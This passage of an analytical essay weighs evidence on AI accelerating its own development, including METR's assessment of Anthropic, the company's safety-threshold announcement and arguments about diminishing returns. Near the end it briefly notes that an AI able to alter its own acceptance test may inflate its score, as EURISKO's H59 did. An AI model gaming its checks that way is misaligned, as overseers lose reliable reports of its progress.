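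Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had many, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and each beats people at certain tasks. Hanson argued that programmers solve most practical problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, and that managing this complexity is the hard part. He therefore thought another tool was little evidence either way. He suggested looking instead at how complex the strongest broad systems turn out to be, and gave the human brain as an example of a broad system.

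Given what was known in 2017, Hanson had the stronger argument about breadth, because success at one game with exact rules is weak evidence about the range of tasks in a whole economy. Yudkowsky's point about speed was sound, but it applied only to problems in which a program can generate its own experience.

Language models are the kind of broad system Hanson was waiting for, and they support each side on different points. One fairly uniform network can translate, write programs and answer legal questions without a hand-built module for each, which favours Yudkowsky. The speed of training also favours him. In 2017 he predicted that Hanson's side might fall back on claiming that AIs can't quickly absorb what people have learned over centuries, but language models now absorb a great deal of it in a few months.

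AlphaGo Zero improved by ignoring human games, whereas language models depend on an enormous body of human text. Broad ability did require a mass of detailed content, as Hanson had said, although models learned most of it in training and programmers did not have to write it by hand. The industry fits neither prediction exactly. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) counts two or three laboratories with the best models. That is more concentrated than Hanson's picture of many firms close together, but no small team has left everyone else behind. Hanson's estimate of timing has held up worst. He thought human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

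### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of this evidence measures whether AI is speeding up its own development. The most direct attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took no payment for the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

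The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The team compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
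| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI help. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence for this share and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. Other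 factors probably also contributed to the gains in late 2025.

The figures cover tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on tasks without them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives the same warning about an earlier acceleration, which seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. AECI also relies on benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

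A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up. The redactions cover key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

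The result does not seem to reflect METR's expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even with the redactions, the assessment is the best direct evidence that AI can substantially speed up the development of better AI.

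However, the company that accelerated relied on the work of thousands of people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. Because people are still part of the self-improvement loop, the acceleration doesn't settle whether the loop could continue without them.

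### Anthropic's threshold

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one of the two ways to meet it is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model does not seem close to that.

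The other way is to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier.

In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that these models had not crossed the threshold.

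Anthropic announced the decision in a stock-market filing on 10 November, basing it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had written that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

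For safety, it makes sense to act on a forecast, because a benchmark trend becomes visible only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But the company hasn't published the forecasts or said which models it has in mind, so the announcement adds little to METR's measurements as evidence that self-improvement will continue.

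### The case for diminishing returns

Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects "lossy self-improvement". He argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which models produce further models, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and no growing friction slows the process. He expects friction to undermine all of these conditions and progress to look closer to linear than exponential.

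Part of his argument is the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. The supporting evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This evidence is weak because patent counts don't measure the value of inventions, and technology advanced enormously after 1900.

Lambert argues that AI agents are already good at research that lowers a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. But a lower error doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful, and the best researchers get many separate ideas to work together. In post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, he says more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. An agent could therefore do well on a benchmark of AI research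 while leaving most of the hard work undone.

METR's assessment, eight months later, partly answers this. If the pace of improvement has doubled mainly because of AI, AI's gains on narrow research tasks must be helping the whole development process. However, METR measured that improvement on well-specified tasks, the kind Lambert thinks AI can optimise. The pace could have doubled on those tasks while the abilities that research most depends on improved more slowly.

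In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates from the best data he had in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress is getting harder, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of other technologies, and he grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

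We can compare Naam's estimate roughly with METR's. If a loop sustains itself when k is 1, Naam's estimate of a loop 5 to 10 times weaker gives a k of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise steady progress by 11 to 25 per cent. METR's central estimates imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a k of about 0.44. That is well above Naam's range but less than half the value at which a loop sustains itself.

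An important weakness of the comparison is that one year's doubling is consistent with two explanations. Anthropic's researchers may have doubled their pace by adopting a powerful new tool, which could happen once with very little feedback, or the feedback may be getting stronger each year as AI takes over more of the work.

Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Mowshowitz replied that people who looked only at released models could reasonably think the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times, which made that view much harder to defend. Even so, nearly doubling the pace is not yet runaway acceleration.

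### How much help a doubling takes

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve by more than twice as fast to double the total. For example, if each used to supply half of the progress, methods must now improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
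2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute hasn't sped up, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Her rough estimate is about 10 times.

In informal polls, some Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to this result. But EconoTimes reports that METR gave those answers little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long.

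Cotra takes the calculation as a sign of how powerful AI help has already become, and thinks that help could compound extremely quickly as models improve. The calculation also supports part of the sceptics' case, because on her assumptions researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress. Returns to extra labour are therefore already falling steeply.

### Limits that belong to fixed heuristics

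Several of the obstacles that stopped EURISKO, such as a lack of useful heuristics in unfamiliar subjects, need not stop a more general improver. The developers of a language model can train it on new material, change its architecture or replace it. If one set of methods stops producing gains, they can switch to another.

At present, though, people make many of the decisions about what to abandon and what to try. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents had to design and run the experiments and interpret the results, and human researchers graded the work. The agents could set up the engineering but did badly at the research, because they didn't use feedback or start again when an approach had plainly failed.

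This is a modern version of EURISKO's inability to improve its main loops. But it is a weakness of particular models, and could disappear as quickly as the weakness in programming that Hall expected to last.

Salvaggio raises the further difficulty that many agents running on the same trained model tend to converge on the same ideas. Hall's argument from the scientific community relied on different people trying different approaches until one worked. A million copies of one model would provide a lot of labour but much less of that variety. Developers could reduce the problem by training several models in different ways, but this would take more computing power.

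### Limits that bind a general improver too

Computing power would limit even a perfect researcher. On Cotra's assumptions, 100 times the research labour with the same computers would make discovery only 10 times as fast. More efficient software eases the limit by letting the same computers run more experiments, but some ideas have to be tested at the scale of the largest models before anyone can trust them.

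Slow experiments also limit progress. By Amdahl's law, if running experiments takes a third of each research cycle, even instant design work could make the cycle only 3 times as fast. More computers allow more experiments to run at the same time, but they don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Weak acceptance tests become a bigger problem as AI proposes more changes. Suppose agents suggest 1,000 changes, of which 20 are real improvements, and the test passes 95 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the useless ones. It would accept 19 improvements and 49 changes that do nothing. A stricter test that passed only 0.1 per cent of useless changes would let through about one. With a sequential test like Fishtest's, confirming a good change would then take only about 2.4 times as many games.

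Stricter statistics don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. An AI that optimises benchmark scores may get better at benchmarks without getting better at research, and one that can alter its own test may inflate its own score, as EURISKO's H59 did. This limit is most severe for goals such as good research judgement, which nobody can score quickly and reliably. It could send self-improvement in the wrong direction as well as slow it down.

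Diminishing returns affect AI researchers as well as human ones, because they come partly from the problems themselves. Extra effort from AI may still outweigh them. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR's finding covers only the next year.
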